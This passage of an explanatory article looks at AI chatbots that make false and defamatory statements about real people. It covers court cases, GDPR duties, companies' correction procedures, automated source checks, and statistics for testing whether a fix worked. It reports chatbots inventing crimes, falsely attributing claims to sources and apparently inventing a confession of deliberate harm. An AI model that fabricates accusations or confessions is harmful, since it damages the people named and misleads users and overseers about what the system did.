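The court has decided much less than the complaint alleges. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead. Google had argued that ordinary users would not take its overviews for fact because they carry a warning that AI may make mistakes. Law360's *Google* (2026) reports that the company repeated this argument in a January brief. Durkin held that it was disputed whether the warning had appeared at all, which is a question for a later stage. He also treated Keene as a limited public figure, so to win, Keene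 must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The dates of his complaints therefore matter a great deal. As of 15 October 2026, Bot Mutiny had found no response from Google to the new complaint.

### Checking an answer against its sources

The Munich court assumed that Google could check an overview by comparing it with the pages behind it. This technical assumption is easiest to defend once someone has complained. An employee could have searched the law firm's article for "Verlagshaus24" and found nothing. The court noted that Google had not made this comparison even after the publishers wrote to it twice. In Keene's case, an employee would have had to read one Wikipedia page.

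Checking every overview before anyone sees it is a much larger task, so it has to be automatic. A support check usually has four steps. A program splits the answer into single claims and replaces pronouns with names, so that "he served time" becomes "James Keene served time". It then collects the passages cited for each claim. A model estimates whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The system removes or rewrites any claim whose support score is below a threshold.

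A far simpler check is to search the cited page for the person's name. This takes very little computation and would have flagged the law firm's article. But it would not have helped Bernklau, whose name is at the top of every article about the crimes that Copilot attributed to him. Misspellings would also cause errors. The overview called the subsidiary "GeraMont" instead of "GeraMond", so a search for that spelling could miss a page that was about the company.

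For Bernklau, the checking model has to tell reporting on a crime from committing one, just as a claim filter does. A good model should usually manage that. It makes errors in both directions, though, and they add up over a long answer. Suppose a check wrongly flags 5 per cent of supported claims. In an answer with ten claims, all of them supported, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

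Suppose that the check catches 90 per cent of unsupported claims, and that an overview contains the eight statements about the publishing house that the Munich court prohibited. The chance that the check misses at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent.

These figures are invented, and they assume the errors are independent. In the Munich case the errors probably were not independent, because several of the accusations seem to have come from an article about the wrong business. A check that recognised this could have rejected all of those accusations together. But if the same model writes and checks the answer, it may confuse the two companies again.

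A developer can lower the threshold for suspicion and accept more false alarms. A false alarm does little harm in an AI Overview because the user still gets the links. The Munich court made a related point, calling the overviews useful but not necessary for using the internet. Removing a sentence does more harm in a chatbot that has only its answer to show.

Correction is also difficult because the text changes. The three overviews about Verlagshaus24 from January and February differed from one another, and checking one does not show whether the next is accurate. To investigate a complaint, the operator needs the exact text and the passages that the model received. The publishers had kept screenshots and printouts. Someone who only remembers what an overview contained is in a much weaker position, unless the operator has stored the answer.

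### What a support check cannot detect

A support check tests whether the cited page supports a sentence, not whether the page is accurate. If a sports club's website gives the wrong date for Schrems and the answer repeats it with a link to that website, the answer will pass the check because the page does support it.

In the Munich case, for example, Google argued that some of the accusations, such as failing to unlock paid content, came from customer reviews. If the overview had summarised those reviews faithfully, a support check would have approved the sentences. The court still treated them as untrue, because a few reviews by unknown users do not prove that a company behaves in a certain way. The comparison the court said Google could make would therefore have removed the invented link to the other firms, but might have left the statements about customer service in place.

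An operator can reduce this problem by keeping the source in the sentence. Reviews can support the claim that "some customers on review sites complain that nobody answered the phone", but not the claim that "the company cannot be reached by phone". The attribution itself can still be false, as "according to Wikipedia" was if Keene's complaint is right. The support check therefore has to cover the attribution as well as the statement.

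Comparing several pages helps only if they are independent. If each of three websites has a 10 per cent chance of giving a wrong date, and none copied from another, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 per cent. If two copied from the third, that chance is 10 per cent. Websites often copy biographical details from one another, and a program that retrieves three matching dates usually cannot determine which page had the date first. Some of the copies may come from a chatbot's earlier answers.

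The check also cannot repair a search that found the wrong person. If a user asks about John Smith the dentist and the search returns an article about John Smith the fraudster, the answer "John Smith was convicted of fraud" is false, even though the article supports it. To catch this error, the system would have to work out whether the question and the article are about the same man, which is as hard here as it is for a filter.

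## What a person can obtain, and how to check that it worked

Holmen, Bernklau and Schrems cannot change a chatbot's weights, filters or search results themselves. They can ask the company that runs it to make changes, complain to a regulator, or go to court. Asking the company is free and usually quickest.

### Asking the company

OpenAI lets people in Europe request the "correction or removal" of false information about them in ChatGPT's output, through an online portal or by email. In April 2024, according to Jobs & Hire's *ChatGPT Faces Another EU Privacy Complaint After Failing to Correct Misinformation* (2024), OpenAI warned that it might not be able to correct every error and recommended that people then have their personal information removed from ChatGPT's output entirely. The current policy offers both options from the start but guarantees neither. It also excludes content that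 OpenAI processes for business customers, so someone who finds a false statement in a bank's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model will probably have to complain to the bank.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns that Gemini may produce inaccurate information about people and says they may have the right to ask for a correction under laws such as the GDPR. A person can file a request in Google's help centre or choose "Report legal issue" in the menu below the answer. The notice applies only to the Gemini apps and does not list AI Overviews as one of them, so a complaint about an overview has to be made another way.

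Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data in Claude's answers, but warns that language models' complexity may make this impossible. Where the GDPR applies, it replies within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex. It asks for the person's name and email address, screenshots or details of the answer, the prompt, and any web addresses involved. It may decline a request if, for example, there is a public interest in keeping the information available, though it is hard to see how that could apply to a false accusation.

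Meta seems to offer the least. All About Cookies' *How to Opt Out of Meta AI Training* describes a form where people can report a concern about a response from Meta's AI and add the prompts and screenshots. Saltman, in *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, found that the form accepted no other kind of request. He quotes Meta's explanation that it gives people no way to "access, download, correct or delete" information from third parties that it may use to develop its AI.

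It is hard to tell how often such requests succeed. OpenAI's figures on California privacy requests include 76,626 requests for correction. The company completed 75,560 of them, almost 99 per cent, at least in part, and responded in less than 72 hours on average. But the figures do not separate requests about false statements by ChatGPT from requests about account data, such as a misspelled name. OpenAI gives being unable to verify the account as an example of why it might deny a request, which suggests that many of the requests concern account data.

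A useful complaint states the exact question and answer, the date, the product and model, and whether web search was on. Without these details, an employee checking the complaint might ask the question once, get a different answer and conclude that nothing is wrong. The person complaining may also have to disclose more about themselves. For example, Schrems would have to give OpenAI his correct date of birth to have the false one corrected.

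### Six remedies, from fastest to slowest

The table compares what a company or someone else can do about a false statement. The last column covers OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

| Remedy | Who can do it | Complete | Selective | Lasting | Does a company offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the output | Developer | If the filter recognises rewordings | Yes for a claim, no for a name | While the entry stays on the list | OpenAI |
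| Correct or delist a source page | Page owner or search engine | Only for answers that use the page | Correcting yes, delisting partly | Until another page repeats the error | Google, for its search results |
| Require a web search | Developer | Only if a search finds the right facts | Mostly | While good pages rank high | OpenAI, after some complaints |
| Decline to answer about private people | Developer | If it works in every wording | No | If the developer repeats it for new models | Partly, OpenAI and Anthropic |
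| Insert a stored correction | Developer | Probably, if the name comes up | Probably | Yes, but each model needs a new test | No known offer |
| Correct the training data | Developer | Not for fabrications | Probably | Only if later datasets keep the correction | No known offer for single facts |

**Suppressing an output** is the fastest remedy because the developer only has to add an entry to a list. A filter on accusations of crime would suit Holmen. A filter would help Schrems less because it could only block the wrong date, not correct it.

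**Correcting a source page** is the only remedy a person can sometimes obtain without the developer's help. If a sports club's website has the wrong date for Schrems, the club can quickly change it. Bernklau has no false page to correct, but he could add a line to his own website explaining that he reported on the trials and was not a defendant. Holmen would have to publish a page denying that he murdered his children.

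If the owner refuses to correct a page, people in the EU can ask a search engine to delist it. The EU's Court of Justice established this right in its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment. In December 2022 it added that a search engine must delist a page if the person provides evidence that information on it is manifestly inaccurate, even without a court ruling against the page's owner. Delisting removes the page only from search results for the person's name, so a chatbot can still find it through other search terms or a different search engine. Delisting also makes everything else on the page harder to find, including true statements about the person.

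**Requiring a web search** takes longer to set up, because the developer has to change when the system searches. OpenAI already makes searches more likely for questions about some people who have complained. A developer could require a search for every question about a named person, which would also protect people who have not yet discovered an error, but many answers would be slower and cost more. The search would find little or nothing about most private people, so the developer would also need a rule for that case. The simplest is that the model makes no factual statement about a private person unless a retrieved page supports it.

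**Declining to answer about private people** goes further, because the model withholds even what it could answer correctly. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes training Claude on written principles that protect privacy, "particularly of non-public figures". One principle was to choose the response "most respectful of everyone's privacy". Anthropic has since replaced this notice and now describes privacy as one of several values that Claude may need to weigh against each other. OpenAI also trains its models to decline requests for private information. These measures are meant to prevent the release of true personal data, but a model that declines to discuss a private person's life also avoids making false claims about it, such as that the person committed a murder.

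Refusing to answer about one person can raise suspicion about them. A general rule also avoids this problem, because the model refuses for every private citizen of Trondheim and not just for Holmen. But someone has to define who is private. A dentist who advertises on the web may want to appear in answers, and a witness in a famous trial may not. Bernklau has published under his own name for years and would probably count as a public figure, so the rule might not protect him.

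### A correction that the model reads

A stored correction is a short note that the system inserts into the model's input when a person's name comes up. A developer could build this from existing parts. When someone asks about Bernklau, software looks up his name in a table of verified corrections and finds a note such as "Martin Bernklau is a journalist who reported on criminal trials and was not a defendant in them." The software adds the note to the question before the model answers. If the name appears only in the model's draft answer, the software can add the note then and have the model rewrite the answer.

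Adding a note about the person combines advantages of filters and retrieval. Staff can find and change the note, as they could a database record, and it lets the model give the right information instead of only withholding the wrong information. The note can also describe the person, so that the model applies it to the right John Smith. Adding a note takes no longer than adding a name to a blocklist, but the developer first has to build the system and test whether the model follows the notes.

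A test of official corrections gives some idea of how to write such a note. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, gave five models the original, erroneous version and the EU's corrected version of 59 passages from EU laws, and asked them to choose the one that applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, and the four larger models mostly chose whichever version came second. When each version was dated and labelled as the original or the correction, those four models chose the corrected version in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. The smallest model, with 7 billion weights, did so in 65 per cent.

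A note that gives only Schrems's correct date of birth may therefore not be enough if a retrieved page gives the wrong one. The note should be dated and marked as a correction of an earlier error. Gracia's test was easy because the labels made the answer nearly obvious. Nobody has shown that a note would work as well in a long conversation about a person, or with a model that has learned a false story from thousands of pages.

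Holmen's note should not mention the murder, even to deny it, because the model might repeat part of the accusation in its answer. The note should only tell the model to reply that it has no reliable information about him.

### Why corrections miss the next training run

**Correcting the training data** is the slowest remedy. It can work for a repeated error, but only if the correction gets into the dataset. Gracia's study suggests that corrections often don't get in, even when a public authority publishes them.

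Gracia looked for corrected errors in four public datasets that developers use to train language models. In one that contains EU laws, the search could test for 2,082 errors that the EU had officially corrected, and 1,989 of them (95.5 per cent) were still there. In a random sample of 100, the correction changed something serious in 46 cases, such as a figure, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. For example, the French text of one directive required companies to keep records for at least one year, when it should have been two. A dataset of research papers also contained about 12,200 that journals had retracted, and it did not mention the retraction for 79 per cent of them.

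An error can remain in copies of a page after the original is corrected. Gracia found at least 124 corrected errors in EU law that still appeared on web pages in another dataset. For 113 of them, the confirmed copy was on a site other than the EU's own.

The models also made some of the same errors. Gracia asked five of them 59 questions whose answers depended on a serious correction, without giving them any documents. Most of the 295 answers gave neither the corrected nor the uncorrected version. Of the 127 that gave one, 57 (45 per cent) gave the wrong one. Only one answer was a version of "I don't know". This does not prove that the errors came from the datasets. In a separate test, a model trained on the legal dataset did not favour the uncorrected passages more than the model it was built on did. An independent repetition would be useful, because an AI model did nearly all the reading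 and grading, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring method.

When a sports club corrects a date about a person on its website, it normally overwrites the old one, whereas the EU publishes corrections to its laws as separate documents and leaves the original text in place. The next program that collects the club's page will therefore find only the right date. But older collections of web text still contain the old page, and developers reuse them. Developers also have no public register of corrected facts about private people to check their data against, and such a register would itself be a privacy problem.

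Gracia recommends that datasets link each document to its corrections, so that developers can remove, replace or label outdated text. A developer that has verified a complaint could also search its next dataset for the false statement.

### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose OpenAI reports that it has fixed the error, and Holmen keeps asking ChatGPT about himself without seeing the false story. If the model still produces the story with probability p in each answer, and the answers are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is

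P(no false answer in n trials) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n answers produces no false ones, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of false answers is below about 3/n. This means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, at least 95 per cent of such tests would have produced a false answer. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

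| Clean answers in a row | Highest rate still compatible | False statements in 10,000 queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Even if none of 300 answers contains the false statement, the model could therefore still make the false accusation in as many as 100 of 10,000 queries. If one of the 300 answers contains it, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the correction is certainly incomplete.

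A test with no accusations also does not prove that the company's measure had any effect. If the model originally accused Holmen in only one answer out of 1,000, a test of 300 questions would produce no accusation about 74 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), even if the company had changed nothing. To measure an improvement, he needs results from before the change, so it helps to run the test before complaining.

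### Different questions, products and versions

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they often are not. If a system always chooses the most probable token, asking it the same question 300 times is only one trial. Every trial should also be a new conversation with the chatbot's memory turned off.

Varying the wording helps, but answers to the same question still tend to resemble one another. In Gracia's results, treating all 127 answers as independent gave a range of 36 to 54 per cent for the share of errors. Allowing for the similarity between answers to the same question widened the range to between 31 and 60 per cent. For the same reason, 300 answers to 30 questions usually give a less precise estimate than 300 answers to 300 different questions.

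The result also applies only to the mix of questions in the test. Suppose Bernklau tries 30 wordings ten times each and none of the 300 answers repeats the false statement. The upper limit on the error rate is about 1 per cent for all the wordings together. But he has only ten answers for any single wording, so its error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. If it is that high and most real users ask in that way, the overall figure is much too low.

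A good set of questions would be in both German and English and use his name with and without his profession. It would include requests for a short biography and for a list of journalists that might include him. It should also include questions that describe him without naming him, because edited and unlearned models often fail on these. Web search should be on in some trials and off in others. Voice features need a separate test, as Starbuck's experience with Meta AI showed.

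A person or a second language model has to read every answer. If the second model misses one false answer in ten, the upper limit on the rate of false answers after 300 clean results rises from 1 to about 1.1 per cent.

A refusal counts as a clean answer in this test, so the person also needs to check whether the correction removed only the false statement. They can ask the chatbot about known facts, such as Schrems's profession and his best-known court cases, and compare how often it answers correctly before and after the change. The questions should include a few about other people with the same name. If correct answers fall from 90 to 60 out of 100, the company has probably suppressed much more than the error.

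Collecting 300 answers by hand takes five hours at one minute per conversation. A program could send the questions through OpenAI's programming interface, but the results might not apply to ChatGPT, because the two can have different filters. OpenAI can run thousands of questions on ChatGPT itself and count how often its filter stops the claim, which shows whether the model is still producing it.

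Every new version of the model needs a new test. Three thousand clean answers from one version provide no such limit for the next, which has different weights and may respond differently to the same note or search result. None of the four companies promises, in the procedures described here, to repeat such a test for an individual. A person who wants to be sure therefore has to keep the questions and ask them again whenever the product changes.

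### What the GDPR requires

In Europe, Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example if a company processes it unlawfully.

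How accurate personal data must be depends on their purpose. *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) discusses an EU court case about a man's exam answers. A wrong answer is still accurate personal data, because it is kept to record what the candidate knew. Similarly, a few errors in a person's sequenced genome do not matter if the data are used only to identify that person.

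People use ChatGPT to find things out, and OpenAI offers it for answering questions. But OpenAI explains in its policy that ChatGPT predicts the words most likely to come next, and tells users not to rely on its output for factual accuracy. On that description, a company could argue that a wrong date of birth is an accurate prediction of likely text. It would be odd to judge the date by that standard, because hardly any user asks ChatGPT a question to find out what text is likely.

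A company could also call the answer an inference rather than a statement of fact. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that this should make no difference, because the duty of accuracy also covers opinions. They define an opinion as a conclusion drawn from known facts. Copilot's link between Bernklau and child abuse could fit that definition, since Copilot may have derived it from his articles. This defense is even weaker for the story about Holmen, because they would not count a statement with no basis in fact as an opinion.

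In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board published preliminary findings on ChatGPT. It said that a company cannot use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR's rules. It also said that warning users about possible errors is helpful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy, because users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about people as accurate. These findings matter because they represent the common position of Europe's data protection authorities, but a court could still disagree.

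The CNIL, the French data protection authority, offered more practical guidance in February 2025. If a model contains personal data and the developer still has the training data, the developer can comply with a request by retraining the model, and can handle many requests in one run. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts other effective measures, such as output filters. It prefers filters that use general rules to keep personal data out of the output, rather than a list of people who have complained. The CNIL also recognises that cost and practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request about a model.

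The two positions are closer than they may seem. The task force rejects difficulty as an excuse for doing nothing, while the CNIL lets a company choose a measure proportionate to the problem. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest weighing the possible harm to the person against the costs to the company. By that standard, OpenAI could hardly refuse to filter an accusation of murder, because the harm is severe and a filter costs little. Retraining a model to correct one wrong date of birth would be disproportionate, but blocking the date or searching the web for the right one would not.

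The rules may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The draft would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to develop and operate AI with personal data. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person. This narrower definition could strengthen the argument that a model's weights contain no personal data, but it would matter less for a false answer that names the person. The draft left the duty of accuracy and the right to rectification in place.

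### What the courts have granted

A regulator can order a company to comply with the GDPR, but noyb's complaint on behalf of Schrems shows that this can take a long time. A person can also sue for defamation, and the chance of success depends heavily on the country, whether the person is well known, and what the company knew.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia decided *Walters v. OpenAI* for the company in May 2025. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned him about possible errors. Walters had also argued that OpenAI acted recklessly by marketing ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent things. The court held that this was not enough, because he had no evidence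 that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

Robby Starbuck's case against Google differs on this point because he had complained. He alleges that he first told Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee tried to help him, did not succeed, and resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini in February 2024. Starbuck sent Google's legal department two letters in July and August 2025, and he lists 22 false statements that its AI made between 14 August and 17 October.

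These statements also show how little a narrow correction might have achieved. Four of them repeat the claim that he took part in the storming of the US Capitol, which a filter could have learned to recognise. The others include several different accusations of sexual assault, a conviction for assault, and a story that he had shot a man in the leg. Correcting the original claim about the white supremacist would have stopped none of them. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

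On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this early stage, the court had to treat Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win. Google relied on the Georgia decision and on its own warnings to users. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas nobody had yet established which warnings Google's users saw. Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding precedent that required this, so he could sue without proposing a fix.

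Starbuck claims that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him and that Google deliberately designed its AI to harm him. Both allegations look weak because his source is the chatbot itself. A language model normally has no access to such usage figures, and it can also invent a confession. Adams allowed both claims for now because she could not rule them out without evidence. Like Keene, Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people responsible at Google acted with actual malice. His letters could help him do that, but the court has not seen them and does not know which statements they mention. Anyone who complains should therefore quote the false sentences and keep proof that the company received the complaint.

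Starbuck later dropped his earlier case against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

German courts have acted faster. In September 2025 the Regional Court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, after Grok's account on X posted a false statement about Campact, a German campaigning association. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court held that xAI had to prove the statement was true, and xAI did not try. The court also held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, because Grok had claimed to base its statements on facts, which would make users more likely to believe them. It found that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by operating the account and publishing the statement there.

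The American cases are mainly about money, while the German injunctions order a company to stop making particular claims. An injunction is closer to what most people want, but the one against xAI covers one statement on one account. If Grok made a different false claim about Campact, the association might have to go back to court. The Munich publishers' injunction against Google also covers only specific statements. Keene's dispute suggests that a company can stop one false claim while its system produces another. A court does not specify how the company should comply, so the company may choose the crudest filter.

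### Silence or reasonable effort

noyb argued in its complaint for Schrems that a company should not use a system to generate data about individuals if it cannot make the results accurate. The strongest reason for this view is that the company chose the technology and earns money from it, while Holmen never agreed to anything. A credit agency could not keep a false debt on file by explaining that its software has no way of changing entries. If technical difficulty were an excuse, companies would also have less reason to develop systems that they can correct.

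The rule, though, if taken literally, would make a language model useless for much of history, politics and law. No developer can guarantee that every statement about a person is accurate, so ChatGPT could not describe Schrems's court cases or name the president of France. It would withhold millions of true statements to prevent a smaller number of false ones. People with a public role could also benefit from having information withheld that the public has good reason to want.

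The companies take the opposite position. OpenAI considers requests in light of what its models can technically do, and Anthropic promises a reasonable effort. Both warn users that answers may be wrong. The GDPR's wording gives this position some support, because it requires reasonable steps rather than perfection. Newspapers and encyclopaedias also make mistakes about people, and nobody expects them to stop writing about people until they make none. Walters's case shows that a warning can work, since the journalist did not believe the answer.

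A general warning appears with true and false answers alike, so it doesn't help a reader decide which ones to doubt. The journalist had the means to check and a professional habit of doing so. An employer who looks up a job applicant may just choose someone else without checking, and the applicant will never find out why. Even when someone points out a mistake, a developer often cannot correct it in the model's weights the way a newspaper can correct an article.

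For private people, noyb's argument is more convincing. If a chatbot says nothing about Holmen unless it has found a reliable page, the public loses very little, and he no longer depends on a filter to recognise every possible fabrication. For public figures such as Schrems, the public would lose too much, so filters, web searches and stored corrections make more sense, even though they all leave some errors.

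A duty of reasonable effort would also be easier to accept if outsiders could check whether a company had met it. At present, a company can reply that it has taken measures, and the person has to find out whether they worked. Regulators could require the company to report which version of the model it tested, how many questions it asked, in which wordings and languages, and how many answers still contained the false statement.
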